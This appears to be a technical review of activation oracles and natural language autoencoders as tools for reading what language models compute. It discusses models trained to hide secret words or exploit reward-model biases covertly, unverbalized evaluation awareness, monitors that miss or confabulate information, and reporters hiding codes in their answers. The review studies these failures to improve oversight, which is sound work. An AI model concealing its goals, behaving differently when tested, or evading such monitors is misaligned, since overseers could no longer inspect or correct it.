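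In the encoded-instruction test, the target receives an instruction in Base64, a standard code that needs no key, and follows it without revealing it. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. But the oracle could in principle recover the encoded text from the activations and decode it itself, much as a reporter might decipher the thief's note. It probably couldn't do so very often, because it is a copy of the original model, which scored only about 15% on a test of whether it had taken in such instructions, while the fine-tuned target scored about 50%. A commenter reported that another model, Qwen3-32B, decodes these instructions almost perfectly, so we would learn much less about the target by testing an oracle built from that model.

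Simply prompting the target worked even better on this test. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations often don't contain the whole decoded instruction, but that a well-chosen prompt gets the target to finish decoding it. If so, the prompt elicits new computation rather than just revealing the result of earlier computation.

Researchers tested whether an oracle could detect misalignment by fine-tuning six models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same harmless prompt, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. Subtracting removes most of what the two models share, including the prompt, so text inversion can't explain an answer about finance.

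GPT-5 then read ten of the oracle's answers, questioned both models in some versions of the test, and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. Its guesses averaged about 2 out of 5, roughly the same as with a specialised method for comparing models. GPT-5 could score 2 by getting the subject roughly right, but to score 4 it also had to notice that something was unsafe. Higher scores may not have been possible, since only one of the six models often gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The test therefore shows that an oracle can help identify the subject of harmful training, but not that it can recognise the harm.

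### The secret word

The best evidence comes from models that play a version of the party game Taboo. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever saying it. The word never appears in the training conversations, so each model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

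Karvonen and colleagues asked the models for the word outright, using prompts from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), and the models gave harmless replies. Given the activations for a whole prompt, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

This is stronger evidence than a correct answer about New Zealand's currency, because recovering the text "Hint me" doesn't help anyone choose between "moon" and "gold". Without activations, the oracle's input is the same for all 20 words. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that no method could then be right more than one time in twenty.

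The oracle could still infer the word from clues. A target might have learned to talk about tides, craters and the night sky without ever representing "moon" itself. If its activations contain those clues, the oracle can work out the word from them. The answer would depend entirely on the target's state, even though the oracle made the inference.

The earlier method adds very little inference, so we can use its score to estimate how much the oracle's own inference might contribute. It is based on the logit lens, which takes the target's final step, the one that chooses the next word, and applies it to an earlier layer. The oracle's extra 17 points could come from reading the word in a form that the logit lens misses, or from inferring the word itself.

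Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found in *Activation oracles significantly underperform* that no oracle could recover a secret word from unrelated prompts. Oracles succeeded only when the prompt asked for a hint or for the word. The activations seem to carry the secret mainly while the target model is processing it, but that would be true whether they contain the word itself or only clues to it. A better test would be to teach a target the word directly, then train it to give only hints that fit another word equally well. An oracle that relied on the hints would have to guess between the two words.

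### Answering when it would be better to abstain

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and found that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. The oracles have no output like the "can decide" output of Demski's programs. Torrielli and colleagues tested several measures of confidence as possible substitutes, using the secret-word task with 6,000 samples for each of four oracles.

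For a written rating, the oracle outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100. Agreement is the share of 20 sampled answers that give the most common word. Forced choice gives the oracle the 20 possible words and compares the probability it assigns to each. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer receives a higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | AUROC, written rating | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, forced choice |
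|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The written ratings are useless because the Gemma-2-9B oracle writes "100" almost every time and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gives higher ratings, on average, when it is wrong. The other two measures show that the oracles have some information about whether their answers are right.

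Most wrong free answers didn't name any of the 20 words. The oracle wrote something like "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. When it had to choose from the 20 words, it picked the right one in a third to a half of these cases, so the oracles get more from the activations than their free answers show. But a list of candidates also makes inference easier, because matching "tides" and "craters" to one of 20 words is simpler than thinking of the word. And someone looking for a hidden goal they haven't imagined won't have such a list.

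In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested an oracle on secret words, and 46.6% of its answers were right. When they kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but these covered only 19.4% of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, this filter would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard roughly 280 right answers.

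That tradeoff is good for someone who can't check the answers. But agreement measures how stable an answer is, not where it came from. The decoder that gave Pakistan as Mohammad Aziz's country of origin might well have given the same answer all twenty times.

### The same words from different states

A direct way to control for text inversion is to give an oracle activations from identical words that the target processed in different states. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) did this with two versions of each puzzle, one complete and one missing a fact needed to solve it. They found 54 fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur in the target's reasoning about either version. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of the 54 cases, and never identified the missing fact.

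In another test, the researchers changed an earlier step in the target model's reasoning so that it would reconsider for a different reason, but kept the same words at the point where they read its activations. The oracle sometimes updated its explanation correctly, but every time it did, the new explanation repeated a keyword from just before that point.

Results were also hard to interpret when the oracle shared the target model's knowledge. When Qwen3 models censor an answer about Tiananmen Square, an oracle can describe what they leave out, but it is built from Qwen3 and learned the same facts. An ordinary copy of Qwen3 that read only the conversation did about as well. The oracle sometimes revealed more without any activations, apparently because its training had made it less likely to censor. The workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*,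 therefore recommends also running every test without activations.

In a more encouraging result, Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards talking like a pirate, but too weakly for a reader of its output to notice. The oracle detected the change, which it couldn't have done from the text alone.

Bauer and colleagues tried to improve the training. They blamed some of the vague and invented answers on the LatentQA conversations, whose questions are often about details that may not be recoverable from the activations. To replace these conversations, they had another language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also trained on text the target had written itself, supplied activations from five neighbouring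 layers, and doubled the strength of the injection.

Together, these changes raised the score on the paper's own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The oracle's answers became more specific and included fewer made-up details, and it also improved on a test with identical words from different contexts.

The new questions could encourage a different shortcut, though, because they concern reasoning that the target hasn't written yet and may not have computed. An oracle that recovers the first part of the reasoning and continues it on its own will often be right, since it is a copy of the target. Making questions hard to answer from the text reduces this risk but also makes the oracle's own reasoning more valuable whenever it succeeds.

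Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks using the full text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as their oracles. They don't regard this as strong evidence, partly because they ran the comparison only once. If the result held up, oracles could still show which activations contain a given piece of information, but they would be no better for monitoring than a model that reads the text. In narrow tasks, their oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

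### Whether a model thinks it is being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better without mentioning the test in its reasoning. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. Researchers can then use the symbol to check whether the model recognised a test. The symbol does seem to track the model's belief, since telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the symbol's rate to below 1%.

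They then asked an oracle, built from the original model, whether the target believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The oracle read an activation from just before the target began reasoning, and they compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers. AUROC in the table measures how well this comparison predicted whether the symbol would appear.

| Source of prompts | Original model without oracle training | Oracle |
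|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.36 | 0.63 |

The oracle's median of 0.63 came from the best of 18 ways of asking. At their best, a linear probe (0.66) and a method related to the logit lens (0.72) scored slightly higher. Some of the signal could come from the prompt's text. On BBH, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. An oracle might also judge for itself whether a prompt looks like a test, and it would often agree with the target because both come from the same model.

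The middle column makes the oracle's contribution look larger than it is. The untrained model tends to rank cases backwards, and reversing its scores gives a median of 0.64, about the same as the oracle's. On this question, the oracle training seems to have corrected the direction of the answer without extracting any more information. The correction is useful because a user without labelled cases wouldn't know to reverse the scores. Donnelly and colleagues also found that the untrained model reached 0.58 with a better choice of question and layer.

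None of this proves that the oracle missed a belief the target already had. The target may not decide that it is being tested until it is reasoning, in which case the oracle would have had little to read beforehand.

### How much computation an oracle adds

An oracle runs a full language model for every token it writes. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers. If researchers save an activation after layer 18 and add it after the oracle's second layer, the oracle processes it through 34 layers before writing the first token. Each later token takes a pass through all 36 layers and can build on what the oracle has already written. A ten-token answer therefore allows up to 34 + 9 × 36 = 358 sequential layers of computation, about 20 times the 18 that produced the activation.

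No published experiment seems to have limited an oracle's depth, size or answer length and measured whether its answers then stayed closer to what the target had computed. Several have changed something related:

- **Size.** *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) used decoders with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to read the same activations from Llama 3.1 8B. A measure of how closely the answers matched the reference answers rose from 0.250 to 0.309. Larger decoders may read activations better or infer more from them, and this measure can't distinguish the two.
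- **Input.** *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) passes activations through a bottleneck that keeps only a few concepts. This limits what the decoder receives, but not how much it can deduce from it.
- **Layers.** In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers switched off an oracle's fine-tuning in some layers, which changed how readily it named a concept. The original model's layers kept running, so the oracle had almost as much computation available as before.
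- **Answers.** Torrielli and colleagues' forced choice limits the oracle to one of 20 words, but it also reveals what the possible answers are.

A simple experiment would be to train several oracles that receive the activations at progressively later layers, leaving each one less computation to work with. Karvonen and colleagues compared only the first two layers. The test would need questions that the target had demonstrably answered for itself and questions for which it had only the premises, such as the clues about the Irish user. If accuracy on the second kind fell at much earlier layers than accuracy on the first, researchers would have a practical way to limit the oracle's own inference. If both fell together, limiting depth would make the oracle worse at reading activations without making its answers better evidence about the target.

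## Natural language autoencoders and the test of reconstruction

An activation oracle is trained on questions whose answers researchers already know, and its answers to other questions can't be checked directly. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that includes a check for every activation. They train a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models in which the first describes an activation in words and the second rebuilds the activation from those words alone. If the second model succeeds, the words must carry much of the activation's information.

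### How the method works

The first model, the decoder, is a copy of the target model. It receives a single activation in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of it in four or five short passages. It receives neither the text the target was reading nor a particular question to answer. The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the explanation and outputs its own version of the activation.

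Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *h* is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Whether a given error is small depends on how much activations differ from one another, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing *h̄* scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from *h̄*, and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

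An untrained copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so both models need a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" there. Claude saw only the text, not the activations, so its summaries are guesses. The decoder then learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

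In the main stage of training, the decoder writes explanations and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations, and a penalty discourages the decoder from drifting too far from the way it wrote at the start. The finished autoencoders reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8.

### What reconstruction rewards

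An ordinary decoder model can be rewarded for a right answer that it worked out by itself, whereas an autoencoder is rewarded only for text that helps rebuild the target's activation. Suppose a target has learned that Mohammad Aziz is French, and its activation represents this. A decoder that guesses "Pakistan" from his name should lead the reconstructor to the wrong activation, so training should discourage the guess. Explanations are also limited to under 500 tokens, so useless remarks leave less room for informative ones.

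This works less well if the activation contains the name but no country, because "Pakistan" is then a clue to the name, and the reconstructor can learn to use it. Any conclusion carries some information about the facts it follows from, even if the target never drew it.

A toy version of the SmartVault shows how much credit an added inference can earn. Suppose the activation is just one number, the diamond's position, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9. The vault covers positions 0 to 4, but the predictor has never compared the two. (The example ignores the scaling to length 1.)

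| Explanation | Best reconstruction | Average squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 8.25 | 0 |
| "Inside" or "outside", always true | 2 or 7 | 2 | 0.76 |
| "Inside" or "outside", always false | 2 or 7 | 2 | 0.76 |
| The exact position | 0 to 9 | 0 | 1 |

An explanation that contains only the decoder's own conclusion scores 0.76, as well as a good autoencoder does in practice. Reversing every answer doesn't change the score, because the reconstructor learns which activations the decoder's words accompany, regardless of what the words mean in English. Training would favor explanations that give the exact position here, but a real activation contains thousands of numbers, too many for the decoder to list. A conclusion that sums up many of them could be an efficient use of the space.

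The reconstructor can add inference too. Since it is a copy of the target's layers, it can repeat the target's computation if the explanation gives it enough of the original text. The explanation could then score well while leaving out everything the target had concluded. In an informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a reconstructor that received the last 64 tokens of the actual text reached an FVE of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the explanations in the same series of experiments. Reconstruction therefore rewards text inversion, which is a nuisance for activation oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw explanations quote the text, but quotation didn't dominate, and the autoencoder can't copy a text that is longer than the explanation.

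Šekrst and Geld (2026) state the general objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Reconstruction tests whether a sentence is enough to identify an activation, but a sentence can do that and still describe the activation wrongly. Anthropic's researchers had already acknowledged that their objective does not require an explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE rose.

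### Editing an explanation

The case for trusting the explanations therefore rests on other evidence, some of it causal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and read its activation at the line break. The explanation mentioned a rabbit repeatedly, and the model then ended the next line with "rabbit".

The researchers then edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both the original and the edited explanation through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the target's activation at the line break. With a strong enough edit, the model no longer rhymed with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that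 of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that the target responds to. It is weaker evidence that the target was already planning to write "rabbit", because pushing an activation towards "mouse" might make the target write about mice whatever it had planned. Earlier work had found such planning in Claude Haiku 3.5 by another method, so the explanation is probably right on this point. But the explanation also included a line about painting in a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

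Another experiment avoids the problem of simply promoting a word. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and adding the resulting difference to the activation, produced more odd numbers than changing the activation randomly. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's choice, and the effect doesn't seem to appear in the public version of the model.

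In safety testing, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool returned its result. But a decoder can also do arithmetic, so the explanations alone couldn't show whether the model had done so. The researchers therefore traced which internal features had contributed to the answer, and found that the model had computed it in advance.

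Explanations can also be useful as leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. An oracle might have confirmed the suspicion, but only if somebody had thought to ask about Russian.

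### Finding a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested whether the explanations help an auditor investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained this model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. One bias favoured recipes with chocolate, so the model kept adding chocolate to recipes.

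Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent, acting as the auditor, had to find the single motive behind all the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it. That is a large relative improvement, but most audits still failed.

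It is less clear where the information came from. The autoencoder trained only on ordinary text, but it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so the decoder's weights already contained information from the invented documents. The decoder might have recognised a chocolate recipe and supplied the rest from memory, as the PersonaQA decoder supplied "Pakistan". However, autoencoders that read a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the broader idea of reward-model bias, and earlier work had found a feature for that idea only in the middle of the model. The choice of layer shouldn't have mattered so much if the decoder had been relying on memory alone.

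As a control, one could give the same decoder activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which had never seen the documents. If the decoder still wrote about reward-model bias, the idea must have come from the decoder's own weights. That would matter a great deal to an investigator who wants to know what the misaligned model was computing when it wrote a particular recipe, but it may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, since the decoder's weights are a copy of the model's.

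### Inferring more than the activation holds

The same doubt applies to one of Anthropic's main uses for the method, checking whether a model thinks it is being tested. According to the explanations, Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers took explanations at 50 random places in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned a test, so the figures don't measure the model's degree of belief. If an explanation wrongly mentioned a test once in 1,000 times, this rule would still flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

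The measure moved in the expected direction when the researchers changed the model's activations to make it more or less suspicious, and it tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. But the decoder, like an oracle, might be judging for itself whether the prompt looks like a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking the target a follow-up question instead, but objected that the target could then combine clues it had not combined before. They speculate that the decoder is less able to do this because it receives only one activation. They also say the most worrying possibility is that the decoder might infer more than the activation encodes and describe structure that isn't there. They note that linear probes presumably have less capacity to do this.

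Both points are reasonable, but one activation can summarise a lot of text, and the decoder, like an oracle, has plenty of computation to add its own inferences.

Later experiments by other researchers suggest that this is a real problem. They gave three open models about 900 competition maths problems and asked for answers with no written working. They read the autoencoders' explanations of the last activation before each answer. On the 123 easiest problems, the explanations for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 contained at least a hint of suitable reasoning for 76% of its right answers but only 14% of its wrong ones.

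Gemma may have been guessing when it got a problem wrong, which would leave little reasoning to report. But a decoder that had recovered the problem and the likely answer could also make up the working, which is much easier to do when the working leads to a right answer. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation explanations from the problem statement alone, the best of ten led to reconstructions as good as those from the real explanation, though a single imitation usually did worse.

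The experiments also showed that an autoencoder can have a good FVE and still miss details. The researchers varied one number in a problem about the price of soup. For all three models, the average activation across these variants estimated the variants' activations better than the autoencoder's reconstructions did. The FVE can still be high on ordinary text, because most of the variation there comes from differences in subject and style. As a made-up example, suppose these differences account for 95% of the variance and details of reasoning for 5%. An autoencoder that captures three-quarters of the first part and none of the second would have an FVE of 0.95 × 0.75 ≈ 0.71.

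### Confabulation

Many of the explanations' claims are false, as anyone can confirm by checking the text. Researchers call a specific false claim like this a confabulation. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the decoder named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. In Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about people or other named things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations.

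Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to tell true claims from false ones by deleting one claim at a time from an explanation and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify the false claims in a single explanation. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text's subject worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. That makes sense, because the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history.

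True claims were also more likely to appear in the explanations of several neighbouring words, so the researchers put more trust in claims that recur. This is sensible, but recurrence, like agreement among an oracle's answers, doesn't show where a claim came from. The analysis also covers only claims about the text. An auditor cares most about what the target believed, and nobody can check claims about that in the same way.

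Better reconstruction doesn't seem to stop explanations from making false claims. In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. A separate model that read the explanations also made better predictions, so explanations can become more informative and less truthful at the same time. The paper proposes a variant, Flow-NLA, that kept much of the improvement in prediction with a smaller increase in confabulation.

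### Starting from false explanations

If reconstruction can't make explanations true, their truth may depend largely on the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. Another research group tested this in 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B by changing the summaries and keeping the rest of the training the same.

In the mildest version, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The decoder learned to add this sentence to all its explanations, but the main stage of training removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that never changes provides no information about the activation and uses up limited space. A fondness for Carthage expressed throughout the summaries took slightly longer to disappear. By step 200, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned the city.

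For the main test, the researchers told Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false but related to the text. One described a Latin American textile craft as the invention of 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, they had Claude Opus 4.8 judge each claim in the explanations for 1,000 new texts. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text, since nobody could check whether it was true of the model's computation.

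| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although over 99% of what one of them wrote was implausible. Training for reconstruction made the false explanations very slightly more plausible and the ordinary ones much less plausible. An auditor who looked only at the FVE would have had almost no reason to prefer either autoencoder.

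The researchers suggested two explanations. The first is that a small amount of truth is enough. Even in its false summaries, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the target uses that word heavily to predict the next one. Another autoencoder, trained on only the final paragraph of the ordinary summaries, which describes the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern, so the reconstructor can recover the truth from them, as in the toy example where "inside" always means "outside". The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

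The study is small, covering one fairly old model with a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for the same model. Even the ordinary autoencoder produced far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6, so the percentages probably don't carry over to larger models. But the Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower FVE, at about 0.61, so better reconstruction doesn't explain why its claims were more accurate.

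### The 2022 proposal and hidden codes

Entrants to a contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had proposed much the same check four years earlier. ARC described a family of proposals in which a second AI would use the reporter's answers for some task, and training would reward the reporter if the answers helped. In the most common version, the second AI had to guess the predictor's activations. Carl Shulman, Mary Phuong and Victoria Krakovna were among those who submitted such proposals.

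The reconstruction test is appealing in the SmartVault because, if two break-ins produce identical video, a direct translator's answers can help another model tell the predictor's two states apart, but a human simulator's can't. Unlike an autoencoder, the reporter would also have to answer people's training questions correctly.

ARC's first counterexample was a reporter that hides a code in its answers. It could use "the diamond is safe" for one kind of state and "the diamond is secure" for another. It could also give arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check, which may convey more information than true answers would. If a thief gets in 1% of the time, a truthful answer to "Did a thief get in?" carries 0.08 bits of information on average, because it is nearly always "no". A reporter that answers "yes" half the time, according to some agreed code, conveys one bit, about 12 times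 as much.

Some entrants anticipated this and suggested removing differences in wording, allowing only a few possible answers, or requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that a reporter might still hide information in its choice of story. If eight consistent accounts of a night at the vault fit the same video, choosing one conveys three bits, and a person would find any of them believable. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this with a feasible amount of computation. It regarded the possibility as an extra pessimistic assumption and gave prizes to proposals that failed only because of it.

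The 2026 results give little support to the fear that the wording of explanations contains a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. It fell much more when they rewrote the explanations to be more coherent, which removed contradictory claims. The researchers don't consider this clear evidence of a code, since the rewriting also removes information. But it suggests that some of the information was in claims that couldn't all be true.

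The experiment with false summaries supports ARC's broader point that answers can help another model reconstruct the predictor's state without being true. It doesn't establish that the false claims encoded information about that state, because the reconstruction may have relied mostly on the last word, which was quoted correctly. Paraphrasing wouldn't resolve this, because the false claims would keep their meaning. A better test would replace the false claims in one explanation with equally false claims from another, keep the last word, and check whether the reconstruction gets worse.

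A second reconstructor could also help detect a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes between an explanation's score with the reconstructor trained alongside the decoder and its score with an independent one. An explanation in a private code should score well only with the first. But the independent reconstructor would have to train on descriptions known to be true, because it could learn the code from the decoder's explanations.

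So far the failures have been cruder than the ones ARC imagined. ARC's dishonest reporter gives consistent answers that fit everything people can see, while today's autoencoders produce false quotations that anyone with the original text can refute. Researchers could penalize the decoder for such errors, which would bring the method closer to the 2022 proposal and probably make the explanations more accurate about the text. But if false claims had been helping the reconstructor, the penalty would push the decoder toward false claims that nobody can check, such as claims about what the target believes.

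## Whether a capable reporter needs its own guarantee of honesty

Most of the failures so far come from reporters that claim too much, but a reporter can also leave something out. If it works out an answer that never appears in its output, people have the same problem with the reporter that they had with the predictor. A July 2026 study found something close to this in activation oracles.

### Oracles that miss one word

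In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Tobias Bersia and Tatiana Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play the secret-word game, each with one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave hints without using the word, while others refused to help. The researchers then trained oracles on activations from the fine-tuned copies, and an ordinary oracle on activations from the original model.

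Bersia and Gaintseva explain in a post about the work that they did this because an auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something might well train an oracle on that very model. The oracle became worse at reading that model, although one would expect the training to make it a specialist. The table covers models that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on the game.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the secret word | Named it or something close |
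|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Training on any secretive model lowered an oracle's score by 23 points, and sharing the secret lowered it by another 36. Every oracle did worse with models that refused to help, and the differences were smaller.

An oracle might miss a word because the activations don't contain it, or because it reads the word but doesn't say it. The ordinary oracle usually found the word in activations from the same models, which mostly rules out the first explanation. When the target gave hints, a linear probe at a layer near the end of the leaf oracle, one of the oracles that failed, correctly picked the target's hidden word from the five 93% of the time, about as often as in the ordinary oracle. But when the researchers applied the oracle's final word-choosing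 step at the same layer, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788 among everything the oracle could write next, compared with 3 in the ordinary oracle.

The probe is weaker evidence than it looks, because each word belonged to only two of the models in this test. The probe could have learned to recognise the models instead of the words, a limitation the researchers acknowledge for similar probes on the targets. There is stronger evidence from switching off the oracles' fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23, which multiplied the probability of the right word by between 1.5 and 3. Removing fine-tuning can't have added information about the word, so the rest of the oracle must have had access to it.

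The other result comes from a model that was hiding both "leaf" and "moon". Each row gives the average probabilities that one oracle assigned to the two words when the model gave hints.

| Oracle | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on a model hiding "leaf" | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Trained on a model hiding "moon" | 0.069 | 0.143 |

The leaf oracle gave "leaf" less than a fifth of its usual probability but lowered the probability of "moon" by only a quarter. The moon oracle more than halved the probability of "moon" and barely changed that of "leaf". Since all the oracles read activations from the same model, the blind spot must come from the oracle, not the model.

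The oracles were also confident when they were wrong. On hints from the model hiding "leaf", the leaf oracle gave an average probability of 0.86 to its top answer but only 0.28 to "leaf". A filter that keeps an oracle's most confident answers could therefore keep these mistakes.

Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the training preserves the tendency to hide the word. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because every oracle started from the original Qwen3-8B, not from a model that had learned to hide the word, and only the training activations differed. A simpler explanation is that traces of the word were present throughout the oracle's training, whatever the question, so they never helped it choose an answer and it may have learned to ignore them.

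The study covers one base model and five planted words, and nobody knows whether natural language autoencoders have similar blind spots.

### Unable or unwilling

A reporter can fail because it fills gaps from its own beliefs, can't express something, or chooses not to, and these failures need different remedies.

Researchers have seen reporters fill gaps with invented details. The decoder that Li and colleagues tested gave Pakistan as Mohammad Aziz's country, although the target had learned that he was French. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists three likely causes of such inventions: a decoder's own expectations about language, limited training, and a poor match between the two models. It proposes rewarding the decoder for recovering the gist, details and wording of the text that the activations came from.

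Reporters have also failed to report what they had read, at least in the blind-spot study. Other omissions are harder to classify. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, an oracle couldn't reliably detect when a model had changed its answer to suit the user if the model's written reasoning didn't mention the user. The activations may not have contained the reason for the change, or the oracle may not have been able to express it.

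Choosing not to answer would require more, because the reporter would have to represent the answer, understand that people want it, and withhold it because of what would happen if they got it. For activation readers, this possibility is so far only theoretical. Researchers have deliberately trained ordinary language models to conceal things, but there seems to be no published case of an activation reader concealing something for reasons of its own.

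The argument still deserves some weight. Christiano and colleagues suggested that a powerful enough model would probably recognise which inputs could appear in its training data. If it reasons about how to get a low loss, it may behave quite differently on inputs that cannot incur one, including those people most want to ask about. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) raises a related worry that systems that understand themselves better may also become better at deceiving people and at behaving well only when they are being evaluated.

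A reporter that is unable to say what the predictor knows can give the same answers as one that is unwilling to. One way to tell them apart would be to vary what the reporter is led to expect, for instance by indicating that someone will check the answer or that nobody will act on it. Mistakes caused by inability shouldn't depend on this. The difference matters because more labelled examples would probably fix an inability, but might only teach an unwilling reporter which answers people can check.

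### The regress

If a reporter might withhold its conclusions, there is a regress, because the reporter then poses the same problem as the predictor. Comparing the diamond's position with the walls takes six steps, and a person can read the code that does it. But a reporter that can work out whether a complicated plan will end with a cabinet falling on the diamond needs its own detailed picture of the vault, and that picture will contain conclusions that the reporter doesn't output.

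People can train this reporter only on questions whose answers they can judge, so they have the same problem with the reporter that they had with the predictor. A second reporter could read the first, but if it has to follow the first one's reasoning, it must be about as capable and will need a third reporter to read it.

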